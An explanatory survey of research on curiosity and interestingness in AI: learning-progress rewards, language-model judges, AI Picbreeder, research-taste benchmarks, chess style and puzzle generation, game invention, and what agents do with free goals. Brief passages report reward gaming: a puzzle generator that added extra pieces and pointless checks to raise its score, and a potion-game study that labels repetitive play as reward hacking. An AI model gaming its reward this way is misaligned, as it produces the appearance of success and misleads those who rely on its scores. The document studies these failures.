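In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes his earliest curious agents. Each had a neural network that predicted what the agent would observe next, and the agent earned a reward in proportion to the network's error. This design assumed that the network would improve wherever its errors were large.

One can measure the predictor's error in bits, as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what then happened. The loss is 0 bits for a correct prediction made with certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The table uses invented numbers for three streams of high and low notes. The first repeats a single note that the predictor already expects, the second follows coin flips, and the third follows a rhythm that the predictor can partly learn.

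| Stream | Loss before practice | Loss after practice | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the learnable pattern, the predictor goes from giving the right note a probability of about 54% to giving it about 81%.

An agent rewarded for surprise receives a reward equal to its prediction loss. At the start, the noise gives slightly more reward than the pattern, and after practice it gives more than three times as much, so the agent turns to the noise more and more often. Practice can't reduce the loss on the noise, so the reward never runs out, and such an agent would keep watching a screen of television static.

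A robot can get stuck in this way without a screen. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes one that might keep running fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce follows ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the wall and the robot's own body.

### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's remedy, which dates from 1991, was to reward improvements in the predictor instead of its errors. His later version treats learning as compression. A regularity in the data lets a program store the data in fewer bits, as the law of gravity replaces long records of falling objects with a short formula. Let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to reproduce $h$, the history of everything the agent has observed. When learning turns the program $p_{\text{old}}$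 into $p_{\text{new}}$, the agent earns

$$r=C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h),$$

which is the number of bits saved. Ignoring the size of the program itself, 100 notes of the learnable pattern go from 90 bits to 30, so they earn 60. The constant note and the noise earn nothing. Once the program has learned all it can from the pattern, that reward dries up too, and the agent does better to move on. This fits musical taste fairly well. As Schmidhuber remarks, a listener choosing the next song wants neither the one she has just heard ten times nor one so strange that she can't find any order in it.

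The formula tests both programs on the same history, so a change of activity doesn't count as progress. Some early robots instead compared their recent errors with slightly older ones, whatever they had been doing at the time. Suppose a robot has an error of 0.8 when gripping objects and 0.2 when following a light. If it switches from gripping to following, it seems to have improved by 0.6, even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that rewarding this apparent improvement pushes a robot towards sudden switches and away from practice.

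Their own system sorts the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations, and splits a region in two when it holds too many. Each region $R$ has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Learning progress in a region is

$$L_R(t)=\bar e_R(t-\tau)-\bar e_R(t),$$

where $t$ counts only the robot's actions in that region, $\bar e_R(t)$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors there, and $\tau$ is typically 15 actions. The averaging keeps a few lucky guesses from looking like progress. The robot then takes whichever action it expects to bring the most progress.

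Oudeyer and colleagues put a physical robot with this system on a baby's play mat. The robot first spent its time on things that were easy to learn and then moved on to harder ones, an order nobody had programmed. It avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

Such an agent is attracted to different things as it learns, but the underlying drive is a fixed objective, like the one in novelty search. Schmidhuber recommends building the drive in, because learning it from scratch could take a huge amount of computation. He also thinks the same drive explains human art, science and jokes, but his evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the grin he noticed in the mirror whenever his juggling improved.

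Progress also depends on what the learner is able to learn. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often one digit follows another, although a short program can compute them. The counting program would make no progress on π, so a reward for progress would steer it elsewhere. An agent trained on this reward can't reliably tell noise from a pattern it can't yet learn. Mathematicians have kept returning to the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, often with nothing to show for years at a time, and this reward would have given them little reason to persist.

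### Asking a language model what people find interesting

Learning progress can also favour dull tasks, because many dull tasks are learnable. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. The agent makes real progress with each arrangement and never runs out of new ones.

OMNI keeps learning progress, which here means the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at a task, and adds a language model as a filter. The model receives a description of the agent's world, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. It then labels other tasks as interesting or boring. If $L_i$ is the agent's progress on task $i$, the agent practises that task with a probability proportional to

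$$w_i=L_i\,m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. A boring task that brings ten times as much progress as an interesting one therefore still comes up a hundred times less often. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has already learned human notions of interest, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring.

They tested the method in Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), BabyAI (a grid world where agents follow instructions), and a simulated kitchen. The table gives the number of tasks the agent learned in the median run of ten.

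| How the program picks tasks | Crafter, all | Crafter, interesting | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

With the language model, the Crafter agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. An agent that is good at collecting wood presumably has little trouble collecting seven pieces.

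The Crafter experiment is a rather easy test of the assumption about human interest. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring variants by changing the numbers, along with 1,023 tasks that the agent could not do at all. The language model GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' list. In further tests, it also handled boring tasks made by combining two interesting ones or renaming one. These results show that GPT-3 could recognise near-duplicates, which is useful, but judging which of several different tasks is worth doing is much harder.

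The kitchen had no list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed them, for example slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The other two methods used random combinations of conditions as tasks, and most were too difficult. So some of OMNI's advantage there must come from proposing feasible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

A language model may be able to correct a flaw in measuring learning progress by success rates. An agent that handles delicate objects well might be close to peeling an egg, but if it has never succeeded, its success rate would show no progress. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could detect from the agent's record that it is close, and they report preliminary signs that it can.

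But human writing mostly records what people have already found interesting, so a model that learned from it may overlook stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues also expect any model that judges interest to become a worse guide once another system is trained to score well on its judgments, so they propose correcting it regularly with human ratings. The mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates the danger, since the solutions came to look different mainly to the judge that rewarded them. OMNI's own experiments don't test this, because no system in them was trained to score well with the language model. If people do keep correcting the model, they can change the standard of interest, but the agent doesn't change it itself.

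### Picbreeder with AI agents

On Picbreeder, users supplied the judgement that the program lacked. Earle and colleagues replaced these users with vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. At the start of a session, an agent saw up to 100 pictures from a shared archive and either picked one to continue or started from scratch. It then bred pictures for 20 generations, as a user would, and published one. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each version of the experiment six times. They compared the results with 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site.

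No agent had a particular picture to aim for, but the experiment was more goal-directed than the original because the instructions told the agents to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. The researchers also had to fix the length of the sessions, because agents that could stop at any time published quickly and often treated each slight variation of a picture as worth sharing.

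Earle and colleagues used four measures. Object recall measures how well the pictures in an archive match 1,824 names of things. Semantic coverage measures how widely the pictures' captions, written by a language model, differ in meaning. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures themselves differ. Tree balance measures how evenly descent is spread over the pictures, and is low when most of them descend from a few.

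| Who chose | Object recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
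| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The standard agents' archives contained dozens of nearly identical pictures, many of them foxes or fishbones, and their semantic coverage was barely better than chance. Replacing a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones made the pictures more varied without making them less recognisable, but replacing more than a quarter lowered object recall.

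Memory had mixed effects. The standard agents could see one previous step. Agents with no memory often published the same picture again, and their semantic coverage was only 0.632. Agents that could see ten steps also did worse than the standard ones, and in several runs they filled the archive with soda cans seen from above. Coverage recovered when agents could see the whole session, but these agents also had instructions to explain how each published picture differed from earlier ones. The recovery may therefore have come more from those instructions than from memory.

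Each personality was a one-line description, written by another language model, of someone such as a bored teenager trying to break the system or a person searching for the yellow of a lemon rind. With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage rose to 0.734, about the same as for people. Earle and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because an agent with an unusual taste would rarely find a picture it liked among the 100 on offer, so it had to start from one it would not otherwise have chosen.

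However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that depict nothing recognisable. Semantic coverage depends on captions, and a model may caption such patterns in very different ways, so part of the high score could come from the captions. If so, the measure of variety rewards noise, which is the same problem as the noisy screen. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each picture several times, which would reveal patterns whose descriptions keep changing.

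Tree balance can't separate the interesting from the merely new either, because random choice throughout scores highest on it, well above people. A score close to the human one doesn't guarantee quality. The agents with ten personalities came closest, but one of them, which was looking for the red of terracotta, published many almost identical squares of that colour. The four measures are more useful together, since random choice has the lowest object recall in the table and people have the highest.

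Earle and colleagues also think that people make larger conceptual leaps. The human car had a frog among its ancestors, while the agents' car descended from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Two hand-picked family trees are weak evidence, but the standard agents also kept breeding from the same few pictures, which fits this explanation. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, that the main difference is that people recognise when an accident is worth pursuing, while the agents tend to get stuck refining what they have. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than the Gemini 2.5 Pro used in the main experiments, did worse and kept returning to mushrooms.

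The agents also bred a skull, though a cruder one than the famous original. When the researchers varied the weights in its network one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull. The picture from the skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent had broken up much more. But no single weight in the agents' network opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some did in the original that people bred. This is weak evidence that a search without a target picture can produce fairly good internal organisation even when no person selects the pictures. As Earle and colleagues point out, the two networks were also built differently, and the skulls themselves were different.

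### Judging which experiments to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problems, so it tests only design and interpretation. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate programming agent carries it out. Every model gets the same agent, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for good judgement.

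Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing a model and that expert needed to reach the same score $s$:

$$M(s)=\frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}.$$

If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

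The improvement is mainly in speed. Recent models waste far fewer experiments, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling progress from noise. Two runs of the same experiment can give different scores by chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured this variation at the start and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

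In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. This skill is useful because researchers learn little from an experiment whose result they can predict, which is also why a constant note earned no reward in Schmidhuber's scheme. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much prediction error was unavoidable because of chance. Guessing that the next score would equal the last gave a baseline error, and the best models closed about half the gap between that baseline and the unavoidable error.

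All of these tasks have a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. The model usually responded by building its own test from public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. It could therefore devise a way to measure success, but someone else had already decided what counted as success.

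Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the submissions against the published literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. A few changed part of a method, but none contained a part new to the literature. The researchers also looked through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs and found nothing new. None of the experts' submissions contained a new part either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive than models. Careful use of existing ideas may be enough to do well on these tasks.

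Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, sees the benchmark results as a sign that AI systems are acquiring the creative intuitions of good scientists, and as evidence that AI will soon be able to improve itself. The results are good evidence of better experimental judgement, which could greatly speed up AI research. They are much weaker evidence of creativity, because the models did not choose the problems and their best submissions contained no new ideas.

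*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problems. Baig and colleagues showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the weakest did no better than chance. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree about 77% of the time, even though the study included only pairs on which the judges felt strongly. The test measured agreement with experts' preferences, so a model could lose points for favouring a proposal that would have worked out better. The models also only had to choose between two proposals, which is easier than thinking of one.

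## Playing for interest and inventing games

In Deutsch's chess example, a program that searches for checkmate can't prefer an interesting position to a winning one, and it can't invent a new game. Such programs also tend to settle on a single way of playing. Researchers have since built systems that play chess in several styles, compose chess positions meant to surprise, or design games that people buy. In each case, someone first had to decide what counted as different, surprising or fun.

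### Ten styles in one network

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program uses both to search ahead. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues turned AlphaZero into a league of ten players that share one network. The network receives a label along with the position, and different labels can lead to different moves.

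To reward variety, the researchers tracked where each player's pieces stood on average and how long it could still castle. Write $\psi^i$ for the averages of player $i$, $\psi^j$ for those of the player most like it, and $d$ for the distance between the two. A move that leads to an arrangement of pieces $\phi$ earns the bonus

$$b=\left(1-\frac{d^3}{\ell_0^3}\right)\,\phi\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j),$$

where $\ell_0$ is a target distance. The second factor is large when the pieces stand on squares that player $i$ uses more than its nearest neighbour does. The first factor is 0.875 when the players are at half the target distance, so the bonus pushes them apart. It is zero at the target and about −2.4 at one and a half times the target, which pulls them back together. Without such a target, players trained for both variety and winning often end up either strong or different, but not both. Nine players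 received a fixed mixture of this bonus and the result of the game, and the tenth received only the result.

The players developed different habits. One usually put a bishop on g2, behind an advanced pawn, while another castled late and sometimes queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players together chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each search ran 400 simulations, as in training. With 100,000 simulations the average fell to 1.65, so longer searches removed some of the variety.

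The variety helped most on puzzles that people had composed or collected because they mislead computers. In a smaller training setup, ordinary AlphaZero solved only 4% of one set of 53 such positions, but 96% after practising from those positions without seeing the answers. Its main difficulty was that the positions were very unlike those in its own games, and players with different habits encounter more kinds of position. For each puzzle, all the players searched for a solution, and a rule used the search statistics to pick one player's answer. In the full setup, the league solved about 9% more of 200 hard puzzles than its best single player, but it gained little or nothing on some other sets. Often one player had found the solution but the rule picked another player's answer.

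The league was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero and took about 57% of the match points. The player trained only to win accounted for 30 of those Elo points. The other 20 came from choosing a player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening against the same opponent. This is more help than a player normally gets.

The nine players with the bonus come close to doing what Deutsch said a chess program couldn't do. Their search adds the expected bonus to the expected result, so a player can pass over the move with the best winning chances for one that leads to more unusual positions. But the researchers chose to reward differences in piece placement and decided how much the bonus counted relative to winning, and no player could revise either decision. A knight on an unusual square also earns the bonus whether or not anyone would find the position interesting.

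### Composing positions that surprise

A chess puzzle is a better test of interest than an unusual style because it has to be interesting as well as sound. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to make the model's own puzzles more surprising. They scored each position with Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

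A good puzzle should have only one solution. Let $w(a)$ be the winning chances after move $a$, on a scale from −1 to 1. The position passes the uniqueness test if

$$w(a_{\text{best}})-w(a_{\text{second}})\ge 0.5.$$

A position passes if the best move gives 0.8 and the next best gives 0.1, but it fails if the next best gives 0.6, because a solver could win almost as easily with the second move.

The solution should also be hard to see. Feng and colleagues treated a shallow search as a stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as a stand-in for the truth. A move is counter-intuitive if the engine has to look far ahead before it prefers that move. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, who reused the measure, write it as

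$$r=0.8\cdot\frac{D}{50}-0.1\cdot\frac{V}{9}.$$

Here $D$ is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move, and $V$ is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. The score must exceed 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish first finds it at depth 7, but a move that takes a queen needs depth 13, since most players would look at taking the queen first.

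The reward was 1 for a position that passed both tests, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one. The model soon produced a single high-scoring puzzle again and again, an extreme case of diversity collapse. Adding a bonus for randomness did not prevent this. The researchers then withheld the reward unless the position and its solution differed enough from the others in the batch and from a store of earlier successes. They also withheld it if the position was too predictable to the model. With these filters, the puzzles became more varied as training went on.

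The model found other ways to score well without making better puzzles. It added extra queens and knights, so the researchers gave no reward to positions with more of any piece than a game starts with. It also gave the defender pointless checks, which make the engine search longer but don't make the solution more surprising to a person.

Training raised the share of positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for the Lichess puzzles. Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3.

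| Source of the puzzles | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Trained model, chosen by program | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Generated, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

The model's puzzles were clearly better than the Lichess puzzles it had learned from, but they beat puzzles from books only after experienced players had picked the best of them. With so few puzzles, their small leads in creativity and counter-intuitiveness over the book puzzles could be due to chance. The comparison may also favor the generated puzzles, because the book puzzles had to pass the engine's tests too, and the researchers chose those with the highest counter-intuitiveness scores, so a fine composition that the formula failed to recognize would have been left out.

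The formula came from people as well. Feng and colleagues set its weights using 84 positions that people had sorted into counter-intuitive and ordinary, many of them from books on creative chess. The model found several weaknesses in the formula but could not revise it. It also never had to give up a win to make a game more interesting, because it composes positions and doesn't play them. Feng and colleagues accept that a high reward doesn't guarantee that people will see a puzzle as creative, and they want human experts to make the final judgment.

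Selkee and colleagues let the user set part of the standard by asking for themes, such as a rook endgame or a fork. Their results depend heavily on the balance between the tests. One version of their training raised the share of positions with a unique solution from 44% to 66%, but the share that were counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. Another version raised the counter-intuitive share to 2.23%, but the share with a unique solution fell to 38%. Somebody has to decide which version is the better composer, because the two versions come from different rewards and the reward therefore can't be used to choose between them.

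### Ludi and the game it invented

Computers were inventing games before they could compose good puzzles. In 2007 Ludi, a program by Cameron Browne, produced several new board games, and a Spanish publisher released two of them in 2009. Browne explains in *Evolutionary Game Design* that Ludi stored each game's rules as a tree and bred new games from old ones by recombining and altering the branches. Computer players then tried out each game, and Ludi discarded the approximately 98% that had serious flaws. It scored the rest on 57 measures of how the games played out, which Browne had previously compared with the scores people gave to games.

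Yavalath, Ludi's best-known game, has very short rules. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. Suppose White has pieces on the first, second and fourth cells of a line. White threatens to fill the third and win, so Black has to play there. If that move gives Black three in a row, Black loses. According to Browne, new players tend to grasp the basic idea at once and soon discover that they can force an opponent to block.

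By 2012, BoardGameGeek players had ranked Yavalath 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games. The designer Dieter Stein had worked on a similar idea but never found rules that worked, and several people have since designed games based on Yavalath's twist. This account comes from Browne's own entry for a prize he later won, but the ranking and the later games are good evidence that people found Yavalath interesting. According to SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies*, Browne was most surprised that Ludi could also predict whether people would enjoy a game.

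Browne chose the measures and used players' scores to find which of them mattered. Ludi could not revise the measures, and it could express only a narrow range of games. In an interview with Opinionated Gamers (2018), Browne called it "depressingly limited" in this respect. Ludi shows that a program with fixed criteria can invent a game worth playing, but this doesn't refute Deutsch, whose example is a chess player who decides to invent a game. Ludi could not decide to stop inventing games, just as a chess program cannot decide to stop looking for checkmate.

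### Breeding rules with a language model

Random changes to a set of rules usually break the game. In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose changes instead. They trained the model on 574 board games written in a programming language for game rules. They removed one part of a game's rules, such as the shape of the board or the way to win, and trained the model to fill the gap. To create a new game, their program removes part of an existing one and has the model write a replacement.

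The program stores the results with MAP-Elites, so each new game competes only with similar games. It gives the lowest scores to games that don't run, that nobody can play, or that turn out badly lopsided or leave players little choice when the moves are random. For the remaining games, it runs ten matches between computer players and measures six things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how evenly the players win
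- how often somebody wins
- how often the game finishes
- how often a player has a choice of moves
- how much of the board comes into use
- how often a player that thinks ahead beats one that moves at random

The final score is the harmonic mean of the six numbers $v_1,\dots,v_6$,

$$f=\frac{6}{\sum_{i=1}^{6}1/v_i}.$$

A game with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of only 0.39. Using the whole board therefore can't make up for always ending in a draw.

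An average run started from 14 games that the model had not seen in training and filled about 118 cells of the archive with playable games, including about 27 cells that no known game occupied. The same model without the archive search filled 89 cells, 15 of them new, though with only three runs the difference in new cells could be chance. People who knew the existing games well then tried the most promising results. One favourite was YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go.

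Many of the other games contained rules that did nothing, such as dice that no player ever rolls. Todd and colleagues were reluctant to penalise these, because a useless rule might become a stepping stone once a later change gives it a purpose. They also say that their six measures are only a minimum, far from enough to show that a game is interesting. The program counts any match as a draw after 50 moves per player, which puts some good games at a disadvantage.

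Other recent systems also rely on simple tests or on people. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), ScriptDoctor writes puzzle games with a language model and accepts a game once a search has found a solution of more than ten moves for every level, even if those moves are tedious. In *AI GameStore* (2026), a person plays each game the model writes and asks for changes until it is good, which took 4.7 rounds on average. Unlike the program in GAVEL, that person can change their mind about what makes a game good halfway through.

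### Whether models can tell that a game is fun

If a language model could recognise fun, a program could invent games without a fixed list of measures or a person directing it. Models are already fairly good at judging whether a game works. In *GameAnything* (2026), a model-based evaluator tested 40 generated games, and its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two human judges. But the judges scored content, playability and presentation rather than fun.

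Agreement was lower in *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), where ten people and three model players tried 100 games that AI systems had made from films. The models' scores correlated with the people's at 0.60 and were 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. Only one person rated each game, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste. The total score also left out the question about overall enjoyment. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,001 games, relies on 11,794 evaluations by human players, on the grounds that automatic checks and model judges overlook what playing a game is like.

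People also disagree about what is fun. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MeepleLM*, sorted about 150,000 board game reviews by five types of player. The adventure game *Talisman* averaged 7.1 out of 10 among players who care about story and 3.4 among those who want a clean system of rules. The researchers trained a small model to predict how each type would rate a game from its rulebook, and compared this model with larger general models on 207 other games. The general models mostly gave ratings near the average, while the trained model reproduced the spread of opinion much better. But it was hardly better at ranking the games. Its rank correlation with players' ratings was 0.28, against 0.26 for GPT-5.1. Leaving ties aside, this means it put two games in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.1.

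It is risky to invent games using a judge that ranks them only slightly better than chance. *PREFER* (2026) nevertheless uses model ratings to decide which rules to change in familiar card games, with the models playing the part of five types of player. The ratings after play were 9.2% higher than with the best alternative method. But simulated players can rate a game more highly without it becoming more fun for people, just as only the engine rated the chess model's pointless checks highly. Model judges at least favour games that people chose to publish. In *Generative Ontology* (2026), a model-based evaluator gave 20 published board games an average of 8.90 for fun and 30 generated ones 8.07, although it may have recognised some of the published games.

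*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. More than 450 people judged how fair or how fun the games would be before playing them, and language models answered the same questions. Models that reason before answering matched people's judgments of fairness much more closely than models that answer at once. GPT-5 agreed with people less than the older o3 did, because its answers were closer to the mathematically correct ones, which novices often miss. Reasoning also helped models match people's judgments of fun, but more advanced models were not consistently better. The models did far less reasoning about fun than about fairness, even though fun is harder to define.

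Imagining how a game would go may matter more for judging how fun it is than knowing what people write about games. In the companion study *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), measures taken from simulated matches predicted people's fun ratings better than most language models did, though OpenAI's o1 was something of an exception.

Collins and colleagues let the people and the models define fun as they liked. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read nearly always considered how challenging a game was and how much strategy it allowed, but they differed in how often they considered its length or balance. So a language model, unlike Ludi, can supply a standard of fun as well as apply one. But these models never played the games they judged, so they had no chance to find one duller than expected and change their definition, as Deutsch's gardener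 did when she saw how well the moss was growing.

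## What systems do when they choose their own goals

Ludi invented games because Browne built it to do so. Other researchers have built agents that pick their own goals, or have given ordinary language models free time to see how they would use it. Some of these models carried out projects with several steps, some wrote philosophy about themselves, and many kept rereading the same files until their time ran out.

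### How an autotelic agent works

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines an autotelic agent as one that generates its own goals and learning signals. The term comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". An agent learning to play a keyboard, for example, needs a way to represent goals, such as a list of target notes or the sentence "play a rising scale". At the start of each practice session, it draws a goal from a probability distribution over the goals it can represent. It also needs a test of success, such as a few lines of code that check whether each note of the scale is higher than the one before.

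The agent then practises by reinforcement learning, with the test as its reward. Its policy, or rule for picking actions, takes the goal as an input, so one network can learn to play both scales and chords. Afterwards the agent adjusts $D$ based on the results and draws another goal. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an agent with the same three parts: a distribution over goals, a policy that depends on the goal, and a reward function.

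If $p(g)$ is the agent's chance of success at goal $g$, practice raises its average success,

$$J=\sum_g D(g)\,p(g).$$

Suppose the agent spends 50% of its sessions holding one note, 30% on a scale and 20% on a fugue, and succeeds 90%, 40% and 10% of the time respectively. Its overall success rate is then $J=0.45+0.12+0.02=0.59$. If the agent chose its own goals to maximise $J$, it would always choose to hold one note and would score 0.9. Designers therefore need a different rule for choosing goals, and they often favour the goals on which the agent is making the most learning progress.

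The designer usually fixes the rule for choosing goals, the way the agent represents them, and often the tests for whether it has reached them. The agent controls only which goal comes next and how well it learns to reach it. Some newer agents have similar limits. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent built around a language model. It starts work by itself when its user has been away for 30 minutes. It picks its own tasks, but it does so using built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and a preset policy rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

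Language greatly widened the range of possible goals. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) points out that goals expressed in language can be abstract and combine into new ones. With ten verbs and twenty objects, an agent can form 200 simple goals, and joining two of them with "and then" gives 40,000. A language model can propose almost any goal that people can describe, and it can also write the test for that goal, as GPT-4 did for OMNI's kitchen. But the tests get harder to write as the goals get more interesting, because code can check whether a scale rises more easily than whether a waltz is sad.

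Researchers who study how language models choose goals usually don't train the models on those goals. The model's weights stay the same, and anything it learns goes into its notes or the session record.

### Free choice in a potion game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. The game has six potions, each with a recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players have 144 rounds in which they choose a potion, try a recipe and see whether the flask fills. A surprise test on every potion follows. Each model played 50 times.

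To measure how widely players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of rounds spent on potion $i$. The last column of the table converts the average entropy into an equivalent number of potions, $e^H$. This number is 6 for a player who chooses all six potions equally often and 1 for a player who always chooses the same one.

| Player | Correct in free rounds | Correct in surprise test | Same potion as in the round before | Equivalent number of potions |
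|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game, which is what an agent would do if it chose its goals to raise $J$. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly chose the first potion on the list and rarely found its recipe. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched between potions more than most but learned little. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people do, and it learned nearly every recipe.

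Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, the exploitation of known solutions to earn positive feedback. That seems harsh, because the prompt described a game about creating potions and GPT-5 did what the prompt described. The rules gave people no reason to learn every recipe either, but most of them kept exploring. Perhaps brewing the same potion 144 times would have bored them, or students who take part in psychology experiments learn to expect a surprise test.

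When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion in 98% of consecutive rounds, while Qwen3's figure fell from 94% to 69%. Telling models to act like a student in a study had little effect. The researchers also had the newer GPT-5.4 play on the same kind of web page that people had used. It repeated its potion 84% of the time and got only 27% of its attempts right. The game gives a clean comparison, but it tests only how players choose among six goals that somebody else wrote.

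### Free time with a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models from mid-2025 three times each. He told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's output from one cycle became the start of the next.

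In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. The model proposed adding a scent that warns ants away from bad routes, turned the idea into a search algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code instead and found four bugs.

In four other runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle, so it changed the experiment to predict only the kind of action. In the remaining seven runs, the model mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

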